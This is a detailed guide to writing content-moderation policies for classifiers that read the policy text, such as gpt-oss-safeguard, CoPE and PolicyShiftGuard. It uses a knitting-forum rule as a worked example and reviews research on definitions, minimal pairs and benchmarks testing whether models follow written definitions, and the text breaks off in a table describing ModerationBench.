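# Writing Content Policies for Reasoning Classifiers

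## What it means for a classifier to read a policy

Content moderation means deciding which user posts and AI-generated content a service allows. The service sets out its rules in a content policy, which moderators apply by hand. Because moderators cannot review everything, large services also run classifiers, which are programs that label each piece of content, for example as "violates" or "allowed".

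For years, content classifiers learned their labels from examples. A newer kind, the policy-reading classifier, is a language model that receives the text of the policy along with each item it judges. Many of these models write out some reasoning before they answer. The policy prompt is the text that gives the model its instructions, definitions, rules, examples and answer format. Editing this prompt changes the classifier without retraining it, so the wording of a policy now helps determine the labels, as training data used to.

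### The task

A policy-reading classifier receives instructions on how to answer, a policy P and a piece of content C, and returns a label: in the plainest case, 1 if C violates P and 0 if it does not. Researchers set the task up in different ways. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, treat P as a set of K rules and require the model to return exactly the subset that the content violates, so the right verdict for the wrong rule counts as an error. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, give the model a list of separate policies and collect one verdict on each. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, shrink the policy to a single yes/no question, for instance whether the content promotes violence. Their model produces a raw score for each of the two answers, z_yes and z_no, which combine into one number between 0 and 1:

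s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The default threshold for a "yes" is 0.5.

A fixed-taxonomy classifier, by contrast, takes only C as input. Its harm categories are set before deployment. For example, the Moderation endpoint that OpenAI offered developers in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. To build such a classifier, developers write a policy, collect thousands of examples labelled under it and train the classifier on them. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI put it in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It learns a boundary from what the violating examples have in common, and changing the policy requires retraining.

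A classifier that reads a policy can label the same content differently when the policy changes, even if the model stays the same. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for guidance on dietary supplements to lower cholesterol. According to NVIDIA, the model marks this request unsafe under its default policy, but the expected label is safe under a custom policy that allows general questions about health and diet.

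Researchers disagree about which models belong to which kind. Calvi and colleagues count Google's ShieldGemma as adaptive, while Zhang and colleagues list it among the fixed-taxonomy models. Kazemi Rad and colleagues place Qwen3Guard with the models that accept a policy at runtime, but the other two teams do not. A product description is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow an unfamiliar policy.

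### From moderators' handbooks to policy prompts

Policies detailed enough to apply line by line grew out of managing human moderators. In 2009, Facebook's moderators worked from about one page of internal rules, which listed things to delete but gave no underlying framework. The Guardian later published leaked training documents that Facebook had given to contracted moderators. These were far more elaborate and covered many categories, with examples that Data & Society's *Facebook Can't Moderate in Secret Anymore* describes as almost certainly real posts.

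In August 2023, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* proposed giving a content policy to a general-purpose language model. Policy experts first label a small number of examples to make a golden set. GPT-4 then reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasons, look for the ambiguity in the policy, revise the wording and run the model again. OpenAI claimed that this cut the policy revision cycle from months to hours. According to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*, GPT-4 labeled about as well as lightly trained moderators, while well-trained moderators did better in every area OpenAI tested, though often not by much.

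In January 2024, two people who had run such teams, one at OpenAI and one at Facebook, published practical advice on drafting. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) reported that off-the-shelf models were brittle labellers that lacked an intuitive grasp of human norms and tended to lose track of longer instructions. Their remedies included headings and bold type, separately defined terms, narrow categories, and a list of what each category includes and excludes. They conceded that the resulting documents take a lot of work to maintain and can be so redundant that people find them hard to read. General-purpose models were also too slow and expensive for live moderation, and Willner and Chakrabarti looked forward to a new generation of models specialised in interpreting policy.

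OpenAI developed a specialised model of this kind, Safety Reasoner, for internal use. OpenAI trained it to label content under a policy, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. In some domains, such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some launches.

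### One call to gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an implementation of the same approach that anyone can download and run. It comes in two sizes, 20b and 120b (roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters). OpenAI wrote the documentation with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), which promotes open-source safety software.

Suppose a knitting forum wants to check a post in which a member advertises a discount at her own shop. The forum's software sends the model two messages. The system message contains the policy prompt and, optionally, a line that sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives medium as the default. The user message contains the post. Common serving software then wraps both messages in harmony, OpenAI's structured prompt format. OpenAI warns on the model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*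 that the model does not work correctly without this format.

In the reasoning channel, the model works through which of the policy's rules apply to the post and weighs edge cases. In the output channel, it gives the label in the format the policy prompt specifies, such as a single 0 or 1, or a short record with the number of the violated rule. If the prompt asks for an explanation, that also goes in the output channel, separate from the reasoning. OpenAI intends the raw reasoning for developers and safety staff and advises against showing it to general users. The forum decides whether its software responds to the label by hiding the post, queuing it for a moderator or doing nothing.

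Because the label comes last, a tight cap on the length of the reply can cut the model off before it answers. OpenAI advises setting no cap if possible and lowering the reasoning effort to save time. The savings are large. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran the 20b model on four A100 graphics processors and recorded these averages per example:

| Reasoning effort | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
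| Low | 8 seconds | 199 |
| Medium | 22 seconds | 570 |
| High | 63 seconds | 1,600 |

The high effort setting took longer than the low one and scored lower in tests. The testers were measuring a competitor to their own model, so a forum should repeat the comparison on its own posts before choosing an effort level.

### Other policy-reading models

Several more models of this kind appeared in 2026, differing mainly in how much text they generate before the label. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, released in June with 4 billion parameters, has a standard mode with a built-in taxonomy and a custom-policy mode with optional reasoning. NVIDIA's own scores don't show whether reasoning helps in general. On one benchmark of custom policies, reasoning raised the score for a game developer's policy from 0.72 to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film producer's policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

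Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, writes no reasoning. It has 3 billion parameters, accepts both images and text and, according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), runs on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor. An operator quickly gets a score for ranking posts but has no reasoning to check when a label looks wrong.

AdaGuard, which researchers at Capital One described in October, falls between these designs. For each policy in its list, the model first predicts whether the case is hard and writes out its reasoning only if it is. The model in *LPG* (2026) keeps most of its reasoning in internal states, which avoids the extra computation of writing it out. The model in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in taxonomy, and operators can add or adjust categories by instruction. DynaGuard, SingGuard and CoPE also label content under a policy that the operator supplies.

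A model that has only learned to spot nasty content will do well on many safety datasets, so the training data must be designed to make a model depend on the policy text. Calvi and colleagues did this by pairing the same text with different questions. One training item describes a plan to set a house on fire while the occupants sleep. The model should answer yes when asked whether the text encourages physical violence, and no when asked about a neighbouring category that the text does not fit. Because the text is the same both times, the model has to use the question to get both answers right.

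### Precision, recall and F1

Most published comparisons of these models report F1, which combines two ways of being right. Imagine 100 forum posts, of which 10 break a rule. A classifier flags 12 posts, and 8 of those really do break it. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

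F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Plain accuracy would flatter the classifier. It labels 94 of the 100 posts correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would score 90.

Two classifiers with similar F1 scores can behave very differently, and F1 can rise even when precision or recall falls. When Calvi and colleagues trained their model on public safety data alone, it had 90.8% precision and 46.0% recall on policies it had not seen, for an F1 of 61.1%. Adding text pairs of the kind just described raised F1 to 84.4%. Recall more than doubled to 95.0%, but precision fell to 75.9%, so about one flag in four was wrong. A forum that automatically deletes flagged posts might well prefer the earlier version.

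### What moderators know and a prompt must state

A policy that has served human moderators for years is rarely ready to use as a prompt, because the moderators have been filling in what it leaves out. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from Spotify, describes how annotators test a draft policy by inventing scenarios, looking for edge cases and reporting back, and how the team settles ambiguities by discussion. The results may end up in the written guidelines, but they probably often stay in people's heads.

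A volunteer on the knitting forum might ask a colleague whether a seller may reply to a question about needles, hear that the team has always let that go, and from then on both of them know. They also know which members are regulars and what annoyed everybody last winter. A policy-reading classifier has none of this knowledge because each call starts with only the policy prompt and the post, so the policy's author has to write it into one or the other.

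A fixed-taxonomy classifier picks up some of the annotators' understanding indirectly, through the labels it trains on. Palla and colleagues add that a large dataset smooths out individual mistakes, such as one mislabelled post among thousands. But a badly chosen word in a policy prompt can affect how the classifier judges every post.

### The four parts of a policy prompt

OpenAI and ROOST divide a policy prompt into four parts. The instruction specifies the model's task and how it should answer. The definitions briefly explain key terms. The criteria describe what violates the policy and what does not, under separate headings. The examples are short, concrete borderline cases, including some that violate the policy and some that do not. The template has room for four to six.

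Suppose that the knitting forum's rule, as its members see it, is "No excessive self-promotion". Put into the template, it leaves most of the page blank:

```
# Self-promotion

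## INSTRUCTIONS
Label the post under this policy.
Return exactly one character: 0 or 1.

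## DEFINITIONS
(blank)

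## VIOLATES (1)
Excessive self-promotion.

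## SAFE (0)
(blank)

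## EXAMPLES
(blank)
```

Three posts come in. In post A, a member announces a discount at her own shop without being asked. In post B, a seller names his own shop in reply to a member who asked where to buy needles. Post C links to a free pattern that its author designed.

The rule has two terms that nobody has defined, "self-promotion" and "excessive", and a sensible person could read them in at least four ways:

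| What the forum might mean | A: discount | B: answer to a question | C: free pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of one's own shop or work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any mention of something one sells | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any mention of one's own shop or work that nobody asked for | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any mention of something one sells that nobody asked for | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Post A violates the rule on all four readings, but each reading gives a different combination of verdicts on B and C, and nothing in the rule favours one reading over another. The verdict on A also depends on "excessive" describing the kind of post. If the forum means how often a member advertises, the classifier can't decide from a single post, and the forum would have to send the member's recent posts along with the new one.

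A model that receives only the bare rule will still return a 0 or a 1 for B and C. It has to take the missing definition from its prior, the notion of self-promotion it learned in training. NVIDIA's sample custom policy begins by telling the model to ignore any policies it has already learned, which is a reasonable precaution when the written policy covers the case. That instruction would not help here, because the forum has not written a definition for the model to use instead. A higher reasoning effort would not help either, because the model could reason its way to any of the four rows and fluently justify a choice that the forum's moderators never made.

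## Defining terms so the written meaning prevails

A new moderator given only the knitting forum's bare rule would probably ask what "excessive" means, but a model just returns a label. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, call this silent failure. They write about social scientists who use language models to sort news reports with a codebook, the researcher's equivalent of a content policy. Human annotators' repeated questions, such as whether a labour strike counts as a protest, used to force these researchers to define their categories.

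The definition of a protest varies from one codebook to the next. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by at least three people who do not themselves use violence. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, sets no minimum size and includes online and violent protests. A report that angry youths smashed shop windows could therefore be labeled a protest in one project and not in the other, and both labels would be correct. A better model can't make this choice for the policy's author. In Halterman and Keith's simulations, raising the model's accuracy made estimates more precise, but they stayed biased as long as the codebook was incomplete.

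The meanings of words like "harassment", "spam" and "self-promotion" also vary from one service to the next, and where a definition has a gap, the model may fall back on the meaning it learned in training.

### Terms that a reader can check

An author can find the gaps in a draft by asking what someone would have to look at to apply each important word.

"Contains a link to the poster's shop" describes an observable feature, so two people who can see the post and the member's profile will nearly always agree on whether it applies. "Excessive" and "offensive" are evaluative terms, and people can disagree about whether they apply even when they agree on everything the post contains. "Posted to drive sales" requires the reader to infer the poster's intent, which the post may not reveal. A model will give an answer for all of these, even though only the link can be checked in the post.

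Authors can often replace a judgement with the features that usually prompt it:

| Draft wording | What the reader must supply | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "excessive" promotion | a view of how much is too much | more than one promotion in 30 days |
| "offensive" comment | a view of what people should tolerate | calls another member stupid, ugly or worthless |
| posted "to drive sales" | a guess about motive | names a price, a discount or a place to buy |

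Each replacement has drawbacks. The last one will miss a seller who writes a story about her workshop and never mentions a price. Unless the author narrows it, it will also cover a member who complains about the price of yarn. But the forum should decide how to handle these cases, and the bare rule left those decisions to the model.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this separation to label images. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and fixed rules then determined the verdict from the answers. All three models agreed on 97.5% of about 475,000 answers. That figure probably overstates the method's reliability, since most features are absent from most images and the models may share some errors.

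Even a clear term can fail if the post lacks a fact needed to apply it. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) gave models several published definitions of protest, one of which requires at least 50 participants. News reports often leave out such details. The models could answer "indeterminate", and Google's Gemma 4 31B did so for 19% to 63% of the texts, depending on the definition. The knitting forum's prompt accepts only 0 or 1, so a model without the fact has to guess. The forum can send the missing fact with the post or write a definition that doesn't need it.

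### Simple concepts first

Willner and Chakrabarti recommend defining simple concepts separately and using them to build more complex ones. Their sample hate speech policy starts with a list of definitions. A protected characteristic is one of twelve traits, including race, caste, religion, disability and gender identity. A protected class is a group of people who share one of those traits. A derogatory slur is a name that has an inherent negative connotation and refers to a protected class or to a person whom the text identifies as having a protected characteristic. The definition excludes reclaimed slurs.

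Each definition uses only terms that the author has already defined, so the author can trace a dispute about a slur back through the definitions. If a classifier flags an insult aimed at accountants, the author can see that accountants are not a protected class because profession is not on the list of protected characteristics. The sample policy makes this explicit with a second list of non-protected characteristics, which includes profession, hobby and political party. It also states that calling someone "she" does not by itself identify her as having a protected characteristic.

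Willner and Chakrabarti observed that when a hate speech policy didn't specify which groups it protected, models often neglected some groups, such as those defined by gender, or protected groups that nobody had intended to include, such as hobbyists. They give no error rates, and newer models may behave differently.

Their chain still ends in a judgement, because "inherent negative connotation" is an evaluative term and the model has only its training to indicate which slurs communities have reclaimed. An author who needs more control could add a list of words. Every chain has to end with words the model can already interpret, and these should be words people rarely argue about, such as "shop" and "reply".

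### The knitting forum's rule, rewritten

Suppose the forum's moderators discuss their three posts and agree on what they want. The unprompted discount in post A breaks the rule. The seller who answers a question about needles in post B is fine, and so is the free pattern in post C. They drop "excessive" and write:

```
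## DEFINITIONS
A **paid item** is a product, class or service that costs money.
The **poster's business** is any shop that the post or the
poster's profile identifies as the poster's own.
A **promotion** is text that names or links to the **poster's
business**, or that offers a **paid item** the poster sells.
A **requested promotion** is a **promotion** in a direct reply to
a member who asked where to get that kind of item.
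**Self-promotion** is any **promotion** that is not a
**requested promotion**.
```

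## VIOLATES (1)
The post contains **self-promotion**.

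## SAFE (0)
The post contains no **promotion**, or only **requested
promotions**.
```

The moderators can test this by hand before using a model. Post A names the poster's own shop and doesn't answer anyone's question, so it gets a 1. Post B also names the poster's own shop, but in reply to a member who asked where to buy needles, so it gets a 0. The forum's software will have to send the model that question along with the post, because the post alone doesn't show that it's a reply. It should send the poster's profile too.

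Post C is harder. If the free pattern is on the author's personal blog, the post contains no promotion and gets a 0. If the pattern is on her shop's website, the post links to the poster's business and gets a 1, which the moderators did not intend. They add a sentence to the definition of promotion: "A link that opens a free item is not a promotion." Now post C gets a 0 wherever the pattern is. A seller could still use a free pattern to bring people to her shop, but the moderators accept this.

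### CoPE's argument for contradictory policies

A clear definition helps only if the model uses it. When the written meaning matches the model's prior, nobody can tell from a correct label which of the two produced it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, designed a training method around this problem. As in Shieldstral's training, the model sees identical content with different labels. Their argument has four steps:

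1. A model can often satisfy a vague policy without reading it closely. If a policy prohibits offensive content about protected groups, a general sense of what people find offensive will produce most of the expected labels.
2. A clear policy leads independent readers to the same label, so each pairing of policy and content has one right answer. Whether the policy is a wise one makes no difference.
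3. Two clear policies can give identical content opposite labels.
4. A model that looks only at the content gets one of the two wrong. On a set made up entirely of such pairs it would score exactly 50%, and to do better it has to use the policy text.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the policy text the model has to use. If the policies differed only in strictness, a model could pick up each one's general tone and flag anything above a matching level of nastiness. It would score above 50% without learning how the policy defines a protected group.

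The training method, Contradictory Example Training, partly guards against this shortcut. For each of seven harm areas, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they then made three to five smaller variants of each policy by removing a subcategory or a definition, for instance by taking one group off the protected list, without changing the rest of the wording. Two such policies have almost the same tone, so only the changed detail can explain a changed label. Each of these areas ended up with about 15 to 25 policies.

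The team used a tool based on GPT-4 to label the same content under the different policies, and corrected disputed labels by hand. To check that each policy was clear, they compared the labels produced by two wordings of it, a procedure they call Binocular Labeling. They then trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on the combinations of policy, content and label to produce CoPE, a classifier that takes English text and outputs a 0 or a 1 without any reasoning. The policies contain no criteria about whether a claim is true or what its author intended, so CoPE's results provide no evidence about such terms.

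For the evaluation, the team held back some of the content and some of the policy variants. They compared CoPE with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, and with Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which they class as fixed-taxonomy models and tested only on policies that matched their categories. The evaluation covered all seven areas, but the results section has scores for only five, and none for violent threats or drug sales:

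| Test set | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 | Best fixed-taxonomy F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, a public dataset) | 80% | 88% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Toxicity | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% | – |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% | 78% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% | 52% |

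These are good scores for a small model, but the last column weakens them as evidence that CoPE reads policies closely. Llama Guard 3 came within one point of CoPE on Ethos, and ShieldGemma came within four on sexual content. Both models have a built-in notion of harm, so they could only score that well if that notion agreed with the written policy on most items. We can't tell from a single F1 score how often CoPE followed the policy on the items where the two disagreed. The held-back policies were also variants from the same families as the training policies, which makes them easier than a policy on an unrelated subject. On harassment, where CoPE did worst, Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the dataset was inconsistent or the category was hard.

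### The same image under different policies

Song and colleagues directly measure what CoPE's F1 scores leave out, though with images instead of text. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 test items built from only 265 images, nearly all of which are acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow an image with nudity that a policy for a family service would prohibit.

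The benchmark's main measure is the Policy Shift Score, or PSS. For each image and risk category, it takes every pair of policies that should lead to different labels and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both labels right:

PSS = average over image–category groups of (pairs with both labels right / all pairs whose labels should differ)

A model that flags everything has a PSS of zero. Its F1 can still look respectable. If half of the items are violations, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 67%. This is roughly what happened to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, on the half of the benchmark whose policies resemble the training policies. It scored 65.9 on F1 and 2.0 on PSS. Averages over both halves of the benchmark show a similar gap for other models:

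| Model | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (specialised for safety) | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, on data that included pairs of prompts with the same image but different policies. Training penalized the model unless its "unsafe" score was higher by a set margin under the policy that prohibits the image. Without the penalty, the same training data produced an average F1 of only 59.2. The full model reached a PSS of 70.4 on policies held out of training, so it had learned more than a fixed set of rules.

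The results for reasoning are mixed. Letting the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-35B reason in writing raised its PSS from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the average time per decision from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. When the team trained their own 7B model to reason before answering, its F1 in the first stage of training was 64.0, compared with 72.9 for a version that answered immediately. Reasoning may help a model not trained for the task but hurt one that could have been trained to answer directly. We can't infer from either result how gpt-oss-safeguard would perform on text.

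Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, chose policies that most people would find strange. Their SafeEditBench consists of 62 pairs of images. One image in each pair contains something harmful, and the other is a copy in which a small edit has removed it, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the images under five policies. The level 1 policy permits so much that no image in the set violates it. Levels 3 and 4 reflect mainstream norms. Level 5 prohibits even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it. The scores are F1 except at level 1, where there are no violations to find and the team used accuracy:

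| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| LlavaGuard-7B (safety) | 49.2 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| QwenGuard-7B (safety) | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts of safety conflict with counterintuitive policies. The level 1 scores support this conclusion. The policy at that level permitted every image, but the general-purpose model classified fewer than half of them correctly, and QwenGuard about one in six. The other scores are harder to interpret. F1 tends to fall when violations are rare, so the low scores at level 2 may partly reflect how few images violate a permissive policy. The general-purpose model also scored almost the same under the ban on kissing as it did at level 4.

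A training experiment from the same work illustrates CoPE's argument. A model fine-tuned on level 1 alone scored 100 at that level and 0 at all the others. It had learned to answer "safe", which was always right under the only policy in its training data.

### When the name and the definition disagree

Political scientists have run similar tests on text by altering codebooks. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) added an exception to a codebook on political violence in Pakistan: the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added a sentence in support of elephants to the documents. The label should change only when both the exception and the sentence are present, and a model passes only if it labels all four combinations of the two correctly. The two models they tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did poorly. The models also did worse when the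 researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "LABEL_1", or attached each name to a different definition.

One of the models, Mistral-7B, did better in one comparison when the researchers deleted the definition and left only the category's name. It also tended to match words, for example labelling an article as a rally because "rally" appeared in the opening sentence, although the article fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

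Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, extended the test with swapped names. They moved every definition in a codebook to a different name, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". A model that follows the written definitions should then use the new names. These are the averages for Mistral-7B over ten such rearrangements, with 1,000 documents from each dataset:

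| Dataset | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

In a smaller test with a single rearrangement, a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the new definition for about a quarter of the protest articles and none of the manifesto sentences. The team fine-tuned two models on human labels, which made them more accurate under the normal codebook but also more likely to keep using the original names. An author who buys a classifier fine-tuned on someone else's labels should consider that it may have the same problem.

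When Mishra and colleagues changed every definition but left the old labels on the examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new definitions was only about 0.02. Relabelling the same examples to match raised the score to between roughly 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the dataset. If someone revises a definition but not its examples, the model may therefore keep applying the old policy.

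Those tests are limited evidence that models ignore definitions, because they used older models that answered without reasoning first. They also paired a term with the definition of a different one, such as calling a rally a march, which a sensible policy wouldn't do. Mamaev and colleagues came closer to what policy authors do. They gave three 2026 models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) competing published definitions of the same concept and counted how often the labels changed. As a control, they also reworded some definitions without changing their meaning.

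For all six concepts and all three models, changing the definition altered more labels than rewording it did. For protests, Gemma's labels differed on an average of 39.5% of texts between two definitions, and on 5.6% between two wordings of the same definition. The changes often made sense. In 2024 the Crowd Counting Consortium stopped including labour strikes in its definition of protest. All three models included a report of nurses picketing a hospital under the old definition and excluded it under the new one, and all three explanations cited the new exclusion.

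The gap was much smaller for hate speech, the concept closest to content moderation. Competing definitions changed 2.9% to 5.0% of the labels, and rewording changed 1.4% to 2.2%. The team had drawn the texts at random, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change. The small gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models fell back on their priors. The study also has no correct labels, so it shows that definitions change the labels but not how often those changes are correct. The assassination labels allow a partial check, because any text that counts as an assassination when the definition requires the target to die should also count when the definition includes failed attempts. The models were consistent in this way for 90% to 96% of the texts.

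These experiments suggest that recent models will usually accept a definition that narrows or widens a familiar word, but that a definition that contradicts its own name is much riskier. If a forum wants "spam" to include polite personal messages from sellers, it would do better to call the category "unrequested sales messages" than to rely on a definition to override the usual meaning of "spam".

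### A test an author can run

The knitting forum can borrow these methods to find out whether its own classifier reads the new definition. It needs a few alternative versions of the policy and the labels that each one should produce:

| Version of the policy | A: discount | B: answer to a question | C: free pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed: only requested promotions violate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
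| Widened: a link to the poster's own free item is also a promotion | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Renamed: "self-promotion" becomes "category K" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A model that relies on an ordinary notion of self-promotion could easily answer 1, 0, 0 every time. It would get every label right under the policy as written but fail the reversed and widened versions. Renaming the term tests separately whether the name itself influences the model. Because the definition stays the same, any change in the labels shows that the model was relying partly on the name.

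Three posts are too few for a real test. The forum should collect several dozen, mostly ones whose labels should change between versions, because posts whose labels stay the same can't show whether the model is applying the written definition or guessing. In each version, the author has to change every line that depends on the definition, including the "safe" section and any examples. Otherwise the prompt contradicts itself, and a failure is weak evidence about the model.

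The forum can score the results as Song and colleagues do, counting a post only if the model labels it correctly under both versions of the policy. Suppose 40 posts should change labels when the definition is reversed, and the model labels 36 of them correctly under the original policy but only 10 under the reversed one. Its score is then at most 25%, even though it was 90% accurate under the original policy.

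Some labels will change even when the policy's meaning doesn't, so the forum should also run the original policy twice and try a reworded version with the same meaning. When Mamaev and colleagues repeated some of their prompts with Claude Sonnet 5, about 8% of the labels changed. A definition has a measurable effect only if it changes clearly more labels than repetition and rewording do.

A model that fails the reversed version but passes the widened one may still be good enough, since the forum has no plans to punish people for answering questions. Failing the widened version is more serious, because the moderators might make that change next year. If the model fails it, they can try a plainer category name, more observable terms or examples with the new labels, and run the same posts again. If the labels still don't change, the forum needs a different model.

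## Boundary examples and past decisions

A definition written in general terms can leave it unclear how a model should classify two similar posts. For example, the knitting forum lets a seller name her shop when a member asks where to get an item, but the rule may not settle whether she can do so when the member only asks which needles are best. Rather than debate the wording, the moderators could label one such reply and include it in the prompt. The example would show the model how to classify that case, but the model would still have to infer which features of the reply determined the label.

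### Allowed cases that resemble violations

The list of allowed content in a policy prompt is most useful when its entries look like violations. OpenAI's sample spam policy allows "HeLLo CLICK here FAST" as a case of poor formatting. A model applying the ordinary meaning of spam would probably flag that message. An entry allowing photographs of finished jumpers on the knitting forum would be useless because no competent model would flag them.

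An author can find these adjacent exclusions by changing one detail of each violation so that the moderators would allow the post. For a post offering a discount at the poster's own shop, the exclusion is a discount at someone else's shop. For an invitation to a paid class that the poster teaches, it is an invitation to a free knitting evening. Both exclusions already follow from the forum's definitions, but listing them means the model doesn't have to derive them, and it helps the moderators notice if a later edit to the definitions contradicts them.

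### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two pieces of content that differ in one respect and have different labels. OpenAI's policies for services used by teenagers contain a good example. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed as a question about an allergy medicine. "Where can I buy Benadryl to try the challenge?" is a violation because it seeks materials for a viral stunt in which people take more than the recommended dose. Only the stated purpose differs, so it must explain the change of label.

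The policy prohibits pointing teenagers to materials for a challenge "when user intent is present", which is vague. The pair also clarifies this phrase by showing that a stated purpose counts as intent but asking about the medicine alone does not.

A model could still treat the word "challenge" as the violation. The same list guards against this with a third example, which is allowed: "Why is the Benadryl challenge dangerous?" None of the three covers a teenager who only hints at the purpose, for example by describing what classmates are doing and then asking where to buy the medicine.

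The knitting forum can write two pairs for its own rule:

| Post being answered | Post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Where can I get bamboo needles?" | "I sell them at my shop, Purl Lane." | 0 |
| "Are bamboo needles better than steel?" | "I sell them at my shop, Purl Lane." | 1 |
| None | "I designed this hat. The pattern is free here", with a link | 0 |
| None | "I designed this hat. The pattern is $6 here", with a link | 1 |

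The two replies about needles are identical, so a model can't label both correctly without looking at the question. They also settle how the policy applies when a member asks which needles are best. The only difference between the hat posts is the price.

OpenAI gives no test results to support the four to six boundary examples in its template, and its practice varies. For prompts that combine several policies, it suggests one or two examples of each label per policy. Its policy on dangerous activities has six examples in the final list and 20 more entries with examples before that. Four to six is a reasonable starting point, but it matters more that each example settles a question the rule leaves open.

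Writing examples can also expose a flaw in the rule. Suppose a moderator proposes the post "I closed my shop today after ten years" as an example. The definition of promotion covers text that "names" the poster's business, and the moderators can't agree on whether "my shop" names it. If they want to allow the post, they could label it 0 and add it to the examples, but changing "names" to "gives the name of" in the definition would settle every post of this kind.

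### How examples mislead

A model may match posts to an example's surface features instead of applying the reason for its label. If every violating example mentions a price, the model may flag a member who asks whether $30 is too much for a ball of wool. Minimal pairs reduce this risk because the violating post and the allowed post share most of their words.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, note that earlier research found language models biased towards the most common label among the examples and towards the labels of the most recent examples. A prompt with five violations and one allowed post may therefore lead the model to flag too many posts. Pairing each violation with an allowed post keeps the numbers equal, and an author can check for an order effect by shuffling the examples.

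An example can also contradict the rule, usually because someone changed the rule and forgot to update the example. In an experiment with outdated labels, Mishra and colleagues found that a model may then follow the examples instead of the new definitions.

### ModerationBench: the written policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared written policies with past decisions on real posts. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four subsets of 1,000:

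| Subset | How the team chose the posts | Unsafe according to annotators | Flagged by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal numbers from each month, March to December 2025 | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine categories such as threats and rudeness | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
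| Safe | Posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities | 0% | 0% |

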